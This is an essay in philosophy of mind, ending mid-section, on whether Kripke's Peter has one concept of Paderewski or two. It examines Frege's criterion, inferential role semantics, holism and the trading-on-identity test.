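# One concept or two? Individuating concepts by inferential role when an agent's inferences are inconsistent

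## Peter, Paderewski and the question of one concept or two

In philosophy of mind, a concept is a component of thought. The thoughts that cats sleep a lot and that the neighbour's cat is missing both contain the concept of a cat. Individuating concepts means saying when two uses of a term express the same concept and when they express different ones. The word and the thing it refers to don't settle this, because people use one word for several purposes and think of one thing in several ways without noticing. A common method is to look at what an agent asserts and infers with the term. Philosophers developed this method for human thinkers, but the question also arises for anything that draws conclusions using words, including language models.

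Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) gives the standard hard case. Peter affirms that Paderewski had musical talent and also denies it. He is sincere and careful, but he wrongly thinks that two men share the name. The case raises the question of whether Peter has one concept of Paderewski or two.

### Term, concept and referent

Every Saturday at the market, Anna buys bread from a man she knows as Tom. She also exchanges curt emails with the treasurer of her allotment society, who signs himself T. Hale. Tom and T. Hale are the same man, but Anna doesn't know this. "Tom" and "T. Hale" are terms, words that an agent uses repeatedly, and each occurrence of a term is a use. The man is the referent, the thing in the world that a term or concept is about. So Anna has two terms for one referent. How many concepts she has depends on how she thinks, and the natural answer is two, because she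 likes Tom but dreads Hale, and when Tom tells her he is moving to Leeds, she doesn't wonder who will do the society's accounts.

The numbers of terms, concepts and referents can differ in other ways. If a friend tells Anna the truth, she may keep both terms but soon think of the man in a single way. English speakers use "bank" for a lender and for the side of a river, so one term expresses two concepts, each with its own referent. Philosophers' stock example of two concepts with one referent is someone who knows Venus as Hesperus in the evening and as Phosphorus in the morning, and takes these for two heavenly bodies. Peter's case involves one term, one referent and perhaps two concepts.

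### Frege's criterion of difference

The usual reason for giving Anna two concepts goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. If a rational person can accept one thought while rejecting another, the thoughts differ. Anna accepts that Tom is good company and rejects that T. Hale is, with no fault in her reasoning, so these are two thoughts. If a thought's components and their arrangement determine which thought it is, the two must differ in the component that picks out the man, since everything else in them matches, and so Anna has two concepts. Penco (2003), citing the philosopher Gareth Evans, puts the principle in terms of sentences: two sentences express different thoughts if someone can understand both and coherently believe what one expresses without believing what the other expresses.

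The criterion depends heavily on the words "rational" and "coherently". Someone at the end of a long night shift may agree that it is cold and wet outside and then hesitate over whether it is wet and cold, but no one would conclude that he has two concepts of wetness. Speaks, in *Individuating Fregean sense*, lists the provisos: the person must understand the sentences and must not be drunk, very tired, confused, distracted or in any other state in which people make mistakes about simple matters. According to Textor, in *Frege's recognition criterion for thoughts and its problems*, the criterion gives wrong results without these provisos but is useless for Frege's own purposes with them.

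The criterion is also better at showing that two thoughts differ than that they are the same. No rational person who understands "every cat is a cat" and "every stone is a stone" doubts either, so no such person accepts one and rejects the other, yet the two sentences express different thoughts. Speaks mentions this as a known difficulty for any attempt to turn the criterion into a full account of when two sentences have the same sense. "Sense" is Frege's word for what a sentence or name contributes to thought beyond its referent.

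### What Peter learns and what he accepts

Ignacy Jan Paderewski (1860–1941) was a Polish pianist and composer who served as prime minister of Poland in 1919. Kripke's Peter first learns the name as that of a famous pianist and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, in a different circle, he hears of a Paderewski who was a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister. Because Peter doubts that politicians make good musicians, he concludes that there were probably two men of that name. Speaking of the statesman, he then assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent".

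Kripke uses a rule he calls the disquotational principle to get from Peter's words to his beliefs. If a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "God exists", then he believes that God exists. The same goes for any other sentence that is unambiguous and contains no words like "you", whose referent shifts with the speaker and audience. A normal speaker uses the words in their standard way. "On reflection" rules out slips and momentary confusion, and "sincerely" rules out lying, acting and irony. Kripke regards the principle, understood as it is obviously intended, as self-evident. People rely on something like it whenever they report what somebody thinks.

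Peter's earlier assent justifies the report that he believes that Paderewski had musical talent, as it would for any concertgoer who had never heard of Paderewski's political career. His later assent justifies the report that he believes that Paderewski had no musical talent. This report is also unremarkable by itself, since if Peter had never heard of the pianist, everybody would take him to be using the name in the normal way, to refer to Paderewski, and would report his belief in just those words. But together the two reports attribute to Peter both a belief and its negation.

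People who contradict themselves can be criticized in a way that people with merely false beliefs cannot, because anyone can in principle find a contradiction among his own beliefs by thinking. But Peter could be a leading logician, review everything he accepts and still find nothing wrong, because only a biographical fact would expose the contradiction. Kripke says that another character, Pierre, "lacks information, not logical acumen", and the same is true of Peter.

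Kripke also states a stronger principle, on which a speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if he believes what it expresses. Suppose that Peter is more cautious than in the original story and has no opinion about the statesman's musical gifts. When asked about the statesman, he does not assent to "Paderewski had musical talent", so by the stronger principle he does not believe that Paderewski had musical talent. Among music lovers he assents to the same sentence, so he does believe it. The contradiction is now in the reporter's beliefs about Peter rather than in Peter's own beliefs, so the reporter cannot attribute it to Peter's confusion.

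### Why a single name makes the puzzle harder

Pierre, who lives in France and speaks only French, says "Londres est jolie" because of what he has heard about London. He then moves to a run-down part of London, picks up English from his neighbours without translation, and says "London is not pretty". He does not realise that Londres is London. The disquotational principle and ordinary translation together imply that he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not.

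One apparent solution to Pierre's case is to reject the translation, since we might say that nobody should render "Londres" as "London" when reporting beliefs. Kripke calls this remedy desperate and points out that it would have to apply to far more than the names of cities. Pierre could just as easily take "lapin" and "rabbit" for two similar species, so we would also have to stop translating the words for animals and trees. The remedy does not help in Peter's case, because he has one name in one language and there is nothing to translate.

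Peter has only one name where Pierre has two, and this matters even more for counting concepts. An observer can sort Pierre's uses by whether he says "Londres" or "London", but Peter always says "Paderewski", so the observer has to sort his uses by what he does with them, including whether he ever trades on identity. Peter trades on identity if he combines a premise from one group with a premise from the other, treating both as about one man, without a further premise that they are.

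Kripke shows that cases of this type do not require the agent to attach different descriptions to the name, such as "the pianist" and "the prime minister". Many people could say of Richard Feynman only that he was a leading theoretical physicist, and could say the same of Murray Gell-Mann, and would still understand the question whether these were one man or two. Pierre might learn "Platon" in France and "Plato" in England, each as the name of a major Greek philosopher, and suppose that there were two such philosophers. He could make the same mistake with a description that fits only one thing, if he knows Londres as the capital of Angleterre and London as the capital of England, and takes Angleterre and England for two countries. The number of concepts is therefore not simply the number of descriptions that an agent attaches to a name.

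### Ambiguity in the language and ambiguity in Peter

One might reply that "Paderewski" is harmlessly ambiguous when Peter uses it. Someone can say "the bank is closed on Sundays" and "the bank is never closed" without contradicting herself if she means a lender the first time and a riverside the second. Both meanings belong to English, so she can use them whatever else she believes. Polysemous words, which have several related senses, are similar. Liu (2025) explains in *Polysemy and Philosophy* that these senses are conventional, unlike those that speakers improvise on a particular occasion.

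In Kripke's story, the name "Paderewski" has one bearer and one public use, and the people who taught it to Peter in the two circles were talking about the same man. If the name is ambiguous, it is ambiguous only for Peter. A lexicographer can establish that "bank" has two meanings by studying how English speakers in general use the word, but the evidence for a private ambiguity is how Peter himself thinks and talks. That is also the evidence for giving him two concepts. Someone who claims that Peter has two names that merely sound alike has therefore moved the question from his thoughts to his vocabulary without answering it.

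In a note, Kripke considers the suggestion that "Paderewski" is ambiguous in Peter's own dialect. If it is, the problem becomes whether other people may translate his sentences word for word into their own English. They plainly could before Peter heard of the statesman, and his later use, considered on its own, seems to qualify as well. The difficulty returns when both uses are considered together. David Kaplan used the same case to argue that whether two sentences have the same form, apart from their meaning, is not a trivial question, though it looks utterly trivial.

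### One concept, two, or no definite number

The view that Peter has one concept and contradictory beliefs fits the public facts. There is one man and one name, and in each circle Peter uses the name as everyone else does. But this view implies that Peter has an inconsistency he could not discover by thinking, and it leaves his behaviour unexplained. He would drop an ordinary contradiction as soon as he saw it, yet he is at ease with this one. Speaks compares him with Paul, who knows that the pianist and the statesman were the same person. Paul finds "Paderewski is Paderewski" trivial. Peter may wonder whether it is true, when he means the pianist by the first use of the name and the statesman by the second, and he would learn something from hearing that it is. Some theories identify a concept by the internal symbol that carries it, or by its origin, as Sainsbury (2011) proposes in *An Originalist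 Theory of Concepts*. Any of them that counts a single concept here has to explain Peter's surprise in some other way.

If Peter instead has two concepts, his beliefs are consistent and his surprise is to be expected. Frege's criterion favours this description if we apply it to particular uses of the name rather than to the name itself. But the description makes it hard to explain how Peter shares meanings with other people. In an example from Speaks, Peter and Paul talk about Paderewski's politics and, a few days later, about his playing. Both conversations go well, and by everyday standards the two men mean the same thing by the name each time. Yet if Paul's use matches Peter's statesman concept in one conversation and his pianist concept in the other, and those concepts differ, then Paul's two uses must differ in meaning, even though Paul is not confused. Since someone could be confused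 about almost any name in the way Peter is, the same argument would divide the meaning of almost any name. A defender of two concepts has to say that in at least one of the conversations Peter and Paul do not share a meaning.

Speaks raises a deeper objection, to Frege's criterion itself. To find out whether two sentences differ in sense, philosophers typically imagine someone else, rational but ill informed, who is unsure whether both are true. This other person produces or considers sentences of his own. His doubts are evidence about the original pair only if his sentences have the same senses as the originals, so the test for difference relies on a prior test for sameness. Speaks concludes that on any plausible interpretation the criterion implies nothing about the sense of any actual sentence. He intends this to cover even versions restricted to cases like Peter's, which may seem to avoid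 the problem because the person in doubt is Peter himself. A milder form of the worry also arises for Peter alone. He uses the name hundreds of times, and an observer who wants to compare his pianist uses with his statesman uses must already have a way of telling which uses belong together.

Another possibility is that the question has no definite answer, because the criteria for counting concepts do not yield a number for someone in Peter's position. Kripke thinks that cases like Pierre's strain the practice of attributing beliefs "perhaps to the point of breakdown", but his diagnosis differs from W. V. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate. Quine argued that several incompatible accounts of what a speaker means can be equally good, whereas in Kripke's cases every available account looks wrong. If we withdraw the belief that Pierre formed in France, we imply that he has changed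 his mind, which he denies. If we deny him the belief that he formed in London, we treat him differently from neighbours who know the same things and speak the same English. Withdrawing both beliefs combines the two mistakes, and keeping both accuses him of a contradiction that he cannot discover by logic. Kripke proposed no solution to the puzzle and wrote that he had "no firm belief as to how to solve it".

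Kripke did warn against false solutions that merely redescribe the case in terms that no longer raise the puzzle. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind* (2024) suggests that Pierre's case is easy to accommodate if one views it from the outside and talks of belief tokens, the particular states in his head, instead of belief types. Kripke grants that Pierre's situation can be described completely and straightforwardly, but such a description does not settle the original question of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Similarly, saying that Peter has two concepts at most describes how his thinking is organised, and does not settle whether "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" is true.

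Philosophers disagree about how far apart the two matters are, as shown by the abstracts in a bibliography of replies at The Logic Museum, an online collection of material on logic. Keith Donnellan took Kripke's puzzle to concern the true nature of beliefs. Graeme Forbes answered in 1994 that it concerns only the trouble other people have in reporting a confused man's beliefs. If Forbes is right, there can be a definite answer to how many concepts Peter has even where no plain English report of his beliefs is satisfactory.

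### Coherent by his own lights

The case for saying that Peter has two concepts rests on a special feature of the story. If we write "Paderewski-P" wherever Peter means the pianist and "Paderewski-S" wherever he means the statesman, the things he accepts could all have been true together, because there might have been two such men. Peter could also do the relabelling himself, since he already distinguishes two people and can say on each occasion which of them he has in mind.

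Kripke takes care to keep his characters in this condition. He contrasts them with someone who asserts "Jones is a doctor but not a physician". That speaker either misunderstands one of the words or ought to be able to correct himself on reflection, without learning anything new about Jones, so the disquotational principle does not straightforwardly apply to him. Frege's criterion similarly requires a rational subject who is not confused. Peter meets both conditions, but many agents do not. A man may say on Monday that his brother is trustworthy and on Thursday that he is not, act on whichever opinion comes to mind, and never suppose that he has more than one brother. An observer can still sort his uses of "my brother" into two consistent sets. But the man would reject the division, and if the observer's only reason for it is that it removes the contradiction, the observer has no independent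 evidence of a second concept.

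## What it means to identify a concept by its inferential role

Independent evidence of a second concept requires an account of what makes a concept the one it is. One such account is inferential role semantics, on which two uses of a term express the same concept if and only if they have the same inferential role. An inferential role, also called a conceptual role, is the pattern of inferences to and from thoughts that contain the concept. Much of the literature is about the meanings of words or the contents of beliefs, but the main arguments apply equally to concepts.

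People infer whole thoughts from whole thoughts, so a word has an inferential role only through the sentences that contain it. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, defines the role of a sentence as a pair of sets, the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead from it. The role of a word is then the set of the roles of all the sentences that contain it. To compare two words, we have to replace each with a blank, or their roles would differ merely because the words are spelt differently. When "Tom" fills the blank in "___ is moving to Leeds", Anna infers that she will need another baker. When "T. Hale" fills it, she infers that the society will need another treasurer, so the two names differ in role and she has two concepts.

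According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, Wilfrid Sellars was arguably the first to put inference at the centre of a systematic theory of meaning. One reason to do so is that responding to things does not seem to be enough for having concepts of them. A device could react to everything red without having the concept RED, because it would not know that red things are coloured or that something red all over is not blue. Scientific terms provide another reason. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, observes that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems, rather than from definitions in words they already understand.

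An inferential-role account doesn't require every belief to have a use of its own. In a passage reprinted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman gives the example of a belief that one has bathed in Coca-Cola, which has a definite content but no obvious function. He attributes its content to the uses of the concepts in it.

### The rules for AND

"And" is the usual first example because two short rules seem to capture everything about it. The introduction rule allows a thinker to infer "p and q" from the separate premises p and q. The elimination rule allows her to infer p, and also q, from "p and q". Suppose Anna writes a small cross between two sentences in her notes only when she accepts both, and later infers either sentence by itself from what she wrote. Her cross expresses AND, whatever it looks like. If she were willing to write it after accepting only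 one of the sentences, it would express something else, perhaps OR.

The rules also explain inferences they do not include. To get from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet and cold", a thinker splits the first sentence into its two parts and joins them in the other order. The tired man who hesitates over this step can therefore still have the concept AND. His hesitation is a lapse, a failure to draw an inference that his concepts and beliefs equip him to make.

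Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), used rules of this kind to state possession conditions, which are the conditions a thinker must meet to have a concept. On his account, a thinker who has AND must find the inferences that follow the two rules "primitively compelling". Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, explains that a thinker finds an inference primitively compelling when she finds it compelling by itself, without relying on other beliefs.

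Not every pair of inference rules gives a word a meaning. Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules: from p, infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q", infer q. Anyone who followed both could infer anything from anything. Defenders of inferential role usually reply, as Nuel Belnap did, that "tonk" has no meaning, because the rules for a new word must not let people derive anything in their old vocabulary that they could not derive before.

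### Which inferences count for an empirical concept?

The inferences that identify VIXEN seem harder to pick out than those that identify AND. Someone who has the concept will infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". But a gardener may also infer that a vixen in spring probably has cubs nearby and will dig up the bulbs. These further inferences seem to come from the gardener's experience of foxes and not from the concept, yet she may draw them just as quickly and confidently as the first two.

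Most words do not have even this much of a definition. Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true because of its meaning alone, and synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is. Block argues that there are too few analytic statements about cats to determine a role. Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. If we blank out "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "puppy", the two patterns are the same. We could separate them by adding that dogs bark, but that is a synthetic truth. We could add how dogs look, but then we have no good reason to leave out their barking.

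Names are the extreme case. Drawing on Kripke's work on reference, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a person need not be prepared to make any particular inference to have mastered a name. Someone could stop believing that Aristotle taught Alexander and go on using "Aristotle" for the same man. So if only definitional inferences count, none could distinguish Peter's use of "Paderewski" as a pianist's name from his use of it as a statesman's name. The two uses differ in role only if we also count what he infers from ordinary beliefs about the man.

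### Versions of the view

Holists count every inference. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, contrasts them with molecularists, who count only a small part of the pattern, which people with different theories can share, and with atomists, who hold that a belief has its content independently of its relations to other beliefs. Molecularists disagree about which inferences to privilege. Some choose the analytic ones, Peacocke chose the primitively compelling ones, and Paul Horwich chose the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. David Lewis proposed that a role need only mostly fit. On this proposal, if three inferences are closely connected with "if", a word that supports any two of them means "if". People can then disagree about the third, but this also increases the risk that more than one concept will fit.

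Philosophers also disagree about whether the relevant inferences are those an agent is disposed to make or those it ought to make. An agent's dispositions include what it would infer in situations that may never arise, and a psychologist could in principle study them without judging whether the inferences are correct. Robert Brandom took the second view in *Making It Explicit* (1994), explaining content by what speakers commit themselves to and what entitles them to it. A child who says "that's a vixen" is committed to its being a mammal, even if she has never heard of mammals. On this view a person can reason badly with a concept and still have it, but something other than her actual reasoning must determine how she ought to reason. The dispositional view avoids that requirement, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, and it is hard to separate those dispositions from the ones that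 determine meaning, especially when an agent's inferences conflict.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example raised the question of whether inferential role is all there is to content. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition. People there reason with the word "water" exactly as we do, but they refer to something else. Many philosophers responded with a two-factor theory, in which an internal role is one part of meaning and reference is the other. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, calls the corresponding aspects narrow and wide meaning. Two men who each say "I am Napoleon" have the same delusion, so their words have the same narrow meaning, although each man is talking about himself. "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" have the same wide meaning, because Cicero was Tully, but someone who does not know this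 will reason differently with the two sentences.

Harman preferred a single role that extends beyond the head to the things that people perceive and act on. Sellars called the steps from perception to language "language-entry" moves and the steps from language to action "language-departure" moves. If a purely internal role is enough for meaning, however, perception and action are unnecessary. This is why Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill could appeal to conceptual role to defend the idea that language models have meanings.

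Peter's two groups of uses share a referent, so a two-factor theorist who gives him two concepts must rely on the internal role.

### The argument from holism

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out the argument that leads from inferential roles to holism:

1. The meaning of an expression consists at least partly in its inferential relations.
2. There is no principled distinction between the inferential relations that make up its meaning and those that do not.
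3. So its meaning consists in all its inferential relations.

The second premise comes from Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. The conclusion has strange consequences. In an example that Block uses, Anna infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" and her brother does not. If the conclusion is right, they mean different things by "snake", "rattling" and "dangerous". The sentence Anna accepts is not the one her brother rejects, so they do not disagree. If she later agrees with him, she has not changed her mind about what she once believed, because the words no longer mean the same to her.

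Block calls the step to the conclusion fallacious. The lack of a principled line between the bald and the not bald does not imply that everyone is bald. Fodor and Lepore also regard the step as a slippery slope. This reply shows that someone can accept both premises without being a holist, but it leaves open which inferences make up a concept.

Other defenders reject the second premise. If we replace "bachelors" with its synonym, "all bachelors are unmarried men" becomes "all unmarried men are unmarried men", which is true by logic alone. Boghossian argued in 1997 that if there is no fact about whether the original sentence is analytic, then there are no facts about synonymy, and so none about what words mean, which few people would accept. His argument makes it hard to dismiss analyticity altogether, but it does not supply enough analytic inferences to distinguish CAT from DOG.

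A defender could also say that the inferences that make up a meaning need not be analytic. Horwich's basic regularities explain how people use a word, and a regularity can do that even if the corresponding statement is false. This proposal avoids Quine's objections to analyticity, but we still have to find out which regularities are basic.

Harman and Block have also suggested replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. Anna and her brother agree about nearly everything to do with snakes, so their concepts would be very similar, and that may be enough for communication. Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are. The proposal may also be circular. If we measure similarity by counting the inferences with "snake" that two people share, we must already know that the other words in those inferences express the same concepts for both of them.

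In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport accepts holism. He represents a thinker as a network of nodes in a computer. The meaning of each node is its position in the whole network, so each node gains meaning as the thinker learns more.

Fodor and Lepore put more weight on a different argument, about how meanings combine. The meaning of "brown cow" depends only on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and the way English combines them. The phrase's inferential role seems to depend on more than that, since someone may think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking this of cows or brown things in general. They conclude that meanings are not inferential roles. We could exclude the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" by counting only analytic inferences, but then we would have to accept the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Block replies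 that a holist can include "dangerous if brown" in the role of "cow". The roles of the two words then determine the role of the phrase, and the only remaining objection is to holism itself.

### Experts who reject the essential inferences

Molecularists avoid these consequences of holism if they can find a few inferences that everyone with the concept accepts, or is at least disposed to accept. Timothy Williamson argues that there are none. For any inference or sentence they might propose, he thinks we can describe someone who plainly understands the words but rejects it. One of his characters thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there are Fs, and also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. He therefore rejects "every vixen is a female fox", and even "every vixen is a vixen", although he learned English in the normal way and talks to other people without difficulty.

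The same problem arises for logical words. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p, then q" and p to q. Even if he was wrong, it would be odd to say that an expert on conditionals did not understand "if". *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes Williamson's argument as "devastating" against any strict link between understanding and assent. Smokrovic defends a weaker link, on which normal reasoners have a spontaneous and perhaps unconscious default disposition to accept the simplest valid inferences. McGee could have such a disposition and override it.

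Boghossian's answer depends on a similar distinction. He discusses an expert, Vanna, who comes to doubt on theoretical grounds that "p and q" always implies p, perhaps because she thinks the rule fails in quantum mechanics. At first she may still feel the pull of the inference when she considers it by itself. In that case she still finds it primitively compelling, as the possession condition requires. Williamson replies that her disposition to find the inference compelling could fade completely without affecting her understanding. She would remember having it and could explain to others where she thought they were going wrong. Boghossian doubts that Vanna would have the same concept as the rest of us if she could no longer see any reason why "Mary ate the apple" should follow from "Mary ate the apple and the pear". Her expertise does not rule out a change of concept, because "simultaneous"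 came to express a different concept in Einstein's theory.

Boghossian also argues that if Vanna's theories are not what persuades us that she understands "and", it should be possible to describe a child who learns the word without ever finding the inference plausible. Paolo Casalegno came closer to meeting this challenge by imagining a woman whose disability prevents her from making any inferences, but who can still look at a scene and say correctly that the box is red and the book is blue. Boghossian answers that she has not fully mastered "and", and that it is hard to see what the corresponding case would be for "if". He adds that describing what one sees may itself be part of a concept's role, and that there may be more than one way to master a concept.

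If different people can master AND in different ways, there may be no single list of inferences that all of them must accept. The possession condition is also most convincing for a few logical words, while disputes about counting concepts mostly concern names and ordinary nouns.

### Arthritis in the thigh, and Mrs T

In a case Tyler Burge described in 1979, a patient has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it is in his wrists and fingers. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

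The patient seems to have had a false belief about arthritis, which the doctor corrected. He didn't reply that he had been talking about some other disease. But if sharing a concept required making the same inferences, he and the doctor would have had different concepts before the conversation, because only the patient was willing to infer "I may have arthritis" from a pain in the thigh. Burge then imagines a community in which doctors use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments that includes the one in the thigh. In that community, a man with the same internal history would say something true with the same words, and he would not be thinking about arthritis. Burge concludes that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on his community.

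One can accept this and still identify concepts by inferential role, provided that the role belongs to the community and the patient defers to its experts. The normative version fits well, since the patient ought not to infer as he does and agrees when the doctor tells him so. But a communal role does not explain why he complained about his thigh. We need his own inferences to explain that, which is some reason to keep both factors.

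Stephen Stich described the opposite case in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Mrs T was an elderly woman who had been young when an assassin killed President McKinley in 1901. She gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he was assassinated, but she did not know what an assassination was or whether McKinley was dead. Most people are reluctant to say that she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. If they are right, keeping a belief requires keeping some of its connections with other beliefs, not just remembering the sentence.

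An atomist can reply that her word still referred to assassination and that she had merely forgotten everything about it. This is less convincing for Mrs T than for Burge's patient, who could still draw many inferences using "arthritis". Stich holds that a person with a single isolated belief has no beliefs, while Rapaport prefers to call it a belief with very little role. That seems a reasonable description of Mrs T's belief too. Her memory faded gradually, and there need not have been a particular day on which she lost the concept.

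### Sharing a concept and having one or two

The case of the patient and his doctor is about whether two people share a concept, while Peter's is about whether one person has one concept or two. The answers can vary independently. Two English speakers can share both concepts that "bank" expresses, and a friend of Peter's who had made the same mistake might share two concepts of Paderewski with him. Burge's patient may or may not share the doctor's concept of arthritis, but there is no sign that he has two concepts of it. He thinks the disease in his wrists has spread to his thigh, which makes sense only if he takes it to be the same disease.

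Evidence about whether two people share a concept can therefore be irrelevant to how many concepts one person has. Williamson's experts may show that people with different logical views can share AND, but nobody suggests that any of these experts has two concepts of conjunction. A community's usage may determine that the patient's word refers to arthritis without determining how Peter groups his own uses of "Paderewski".

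Holism threatens sharing more directly. Two people share a concept only if its role is the same for both, and on the holistic version that role reflects everything a person believes. Any two people differ in some beliefs, so their roles never match exactly. But one person at one time may have only a single body of beliefs. If everything Anna believes about Tom is available to her whenever she uses his name, then her uses of it at the market and at home have the same role, however many inferences we count. A holist can therefore say that she has one concept of Tom, even if nobody else shares it.

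Hartry Field made this more precise in 1977 by using degrees of confidence instead of inferences. In his version, two sentences A and B have the same role for a person if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C, where P(A | C) is her confidence in A supposing C is true. Let A be "Tom is moving to Leeds", B be "T. Hale is moving to Leeds", and C be "Tom says that he is moving to Leeds". For Anna, P(A | C) is high and P(B | C) is low, so A and B have different roles. Block notes that this criterion can establish sameness of meaning only within one person, not between people, because the probabilities are that person's own.

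Holism still causes some problems for a single person's concepts. Anna's role for "Tom" changes whenever she learns something about him, so on a strict version she does not keep the same concept. The criterion is also very demanding, because C can be a supposition that she thinks is false. Even after a friend tells her that Tom is T. Hale, she can suppose that they are two men and that Tom says he is moving. On that supposition, A is still more probable than B.

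Peter's case raises a more basic difficulty, because Field's criterion compares two sentences and "Paderewski had musical talent" is only one. Peter's confidence in it depends on whom he takes the speaker to mean, so we can apply the criterion only after sorting his uses of the name. We also can't assume, as we did with Anna, that he can draw on what he believes about Paderewski whenever he uses the name. When a music lover tells him that Paderewski is playing in Paris on Friday, he does not infer that the prime minister will be away.

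## The test: does the agent combine what it believes?

Peter does not combine the news of the Paris concert with his belief that Paderewski is prime minister. If he had learned both things about the pianist, he would have combined them without effort. A widely used test for whether an agent has one concept or two is whether it combines its beliefs in this way. We can apply the test without deciding which beliefs about pianists or politicians help make up the concept.

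### Inferences with and without an identity premise

In an example from Clarke's *Mental Filing Systems* (2022), Lucy knows that Honey is a dog and learns that Honey hates going out in the rain. She infers that at least one dog hates going out in the rain. Her inference has this form:

1. a is F.
2. a is G.
3. So something is both F and G.

The inference is valid if we take both uses of "a" to stand for the same thing, as repeated letters do in logic textbooks. If the second premise were "b is G", the conclusion would not follow until we added that a is b. Similarly, if Lucy had known the dog only as "H", she would have needed to learn that H is Honey. This identity premise lets a thinker replace one name with the other. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, someone who knows that Istanbul is Constantinople and that Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia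 can infer that Constantinople straddles them too.

Peter's premises repeat the name "Paderewski", as Lucy's do, but he treats it as two names. So to know whether a thinker needs an identity premise, we have to know whether the thinker treats the two uses as the same name, and we can't tell this from the spelling.

A thinker who combines the two beliefs without such a premise is trading on identity. Goodsell (2013), in *Mental Files*, also rules out reliance on any other representation that implies the beliefs are about the same thing. If a friend tells Anna that Tom is T. Hale, and she concludes that the society's treasurer is moving to Leeds, she is not trading on identity, because she has a premise that connects Tom and T. Hale.

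John Campbell argued in *Is Sense Transparent?* (1987–88) that every thinker must trade on identity somewhere. Suppose Anna could never do it. She believes that Tom bakes bread and that Tom is moving to Leeds. She would need the premise "Tom is Tom" to conclude that a baker is moving to Leeds. That premise helps only if she takes its first "Tom" to be the man who bakes and its second to be the man who is moving. She would need two more premises to make those connections, then four more to connect those, and she would never reach the conclusion. Making the extra premises unconscious wouldn't help, since they would still need connecting.

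Goodsell finds two gaps in this argument. First, Anna might instead have a premise about her own thoughts, that "Tom" in one belief and "Tom" in the other refer to the same thing. This would connect the beliefs directly, so it would not start a regress. Goodsell rejects this because infants and animals also combine information about objects, and there is little reason to think they have thoughts about their thoughts. Second, the regress shows only that thinkers trade on identity at some point. Anna might use "Tom is Tom" every time and trade on identity only when connecting it to her other beliefs. Goodsell replies that this proposal doesn't match how reasoning seems from the inside, and that it makes simple achievements, such as following a bird by eye, too intellectual.

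An observer cannot always tell how a thinker reached a conclusion. Paul, who knows that the pianist was the statesman, will also conclude that a prime minister is playing in Paris, but we cannot tell from his conclusion whether he used that knowledge as a premise.

### More than deduction

Agents trade on identity when they decide what to do, as well as in arguments with stated premises. Goodman and Gray, in *Mental Filing*, describe someone who believes that Hesperus is visible, wants to see Hesperus, and therefore decides to look at the sky. She has combined a belief with a desire. If she had wanted to see Phosphorus, she would have needed to know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. In a similar case from Clarke, Kripke's Pierre is at a station in Paris, wants to go to Londres, and sees a train for London, but he does not plan to catch it until a stranger tells him that Londres is London. An agent's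 plans and actions are therefore evidence about its concepts, along with what it says.

Perception provides simpler cases. Goodsell quotes Ruth Millikan's example of someone who perceives that one thing is orange, another round, another sweet-smelling, another the size of a fist and another within reach. She has probably found an orange she can pick up only if these are all the same thing. Goodsell also points out that thinkers treat predicates the same way as names. When Mary infers from "Jack is a fool" and "Alice is a fool" that there are at least two fools, she takes both uses of "fool" together. So the test applies to general concepts such as VIXEN as well as concepts of individuals.

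The claim that a thinker "can" trade on identity is ambiguous. Goodman and Gray observe that writers sometimes mean that she is able to make the inference and sometimes that it would be rational for her to make it. Goodman, in *Trading on Identity and Singular Thought*, adds that "trading on identity" is used both for a kind of inference and for a kind of process that grounds inferences. Clarke argues that the disposition has priority, because it makes no sense to ask whether someone may rely on a presupposed identity if she is not disposed to rely on it. An observer also has more direct evidence of what an agent is disposed to infer than of what it would be rational for her to infer. If "can" is read as ability, the test is that two uses of a term by one agent at one time express the same concept if and only if the agent can trade on their identity.

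### The test applied to Peter

In Kripke's story, Peter sees no contradiction in what he accepts about Paderewski's talent. The other entries in the table are obvious additions to the story.

| What Peter accepts or learns | What he does |
|---|---|
| Among music lovers: "Paderewski is playing in Paris on Friday" and "Paderewski wrote an opera" | Concludes that someone who wrote an opera is playing in Paris on Friday |
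| Among politicians: "Paderewski is prime minister" and "Paderewski signed the treaty" | Concludes that a prime minister signed the treaty |
| One from each: "Paderewski is playing in Paris on Friday" and "Paderewski is prime minister" | Refuses to conclude that a prime minister is playing in Paris on Friday |
| "Paderewski had musical talent" and "Paderewski had no musical talent" | Sees no contradiction and explains that these are two men |
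| The pianist was the statesman | Gives up one of his claims about talent and draws the conclusion about Paris |
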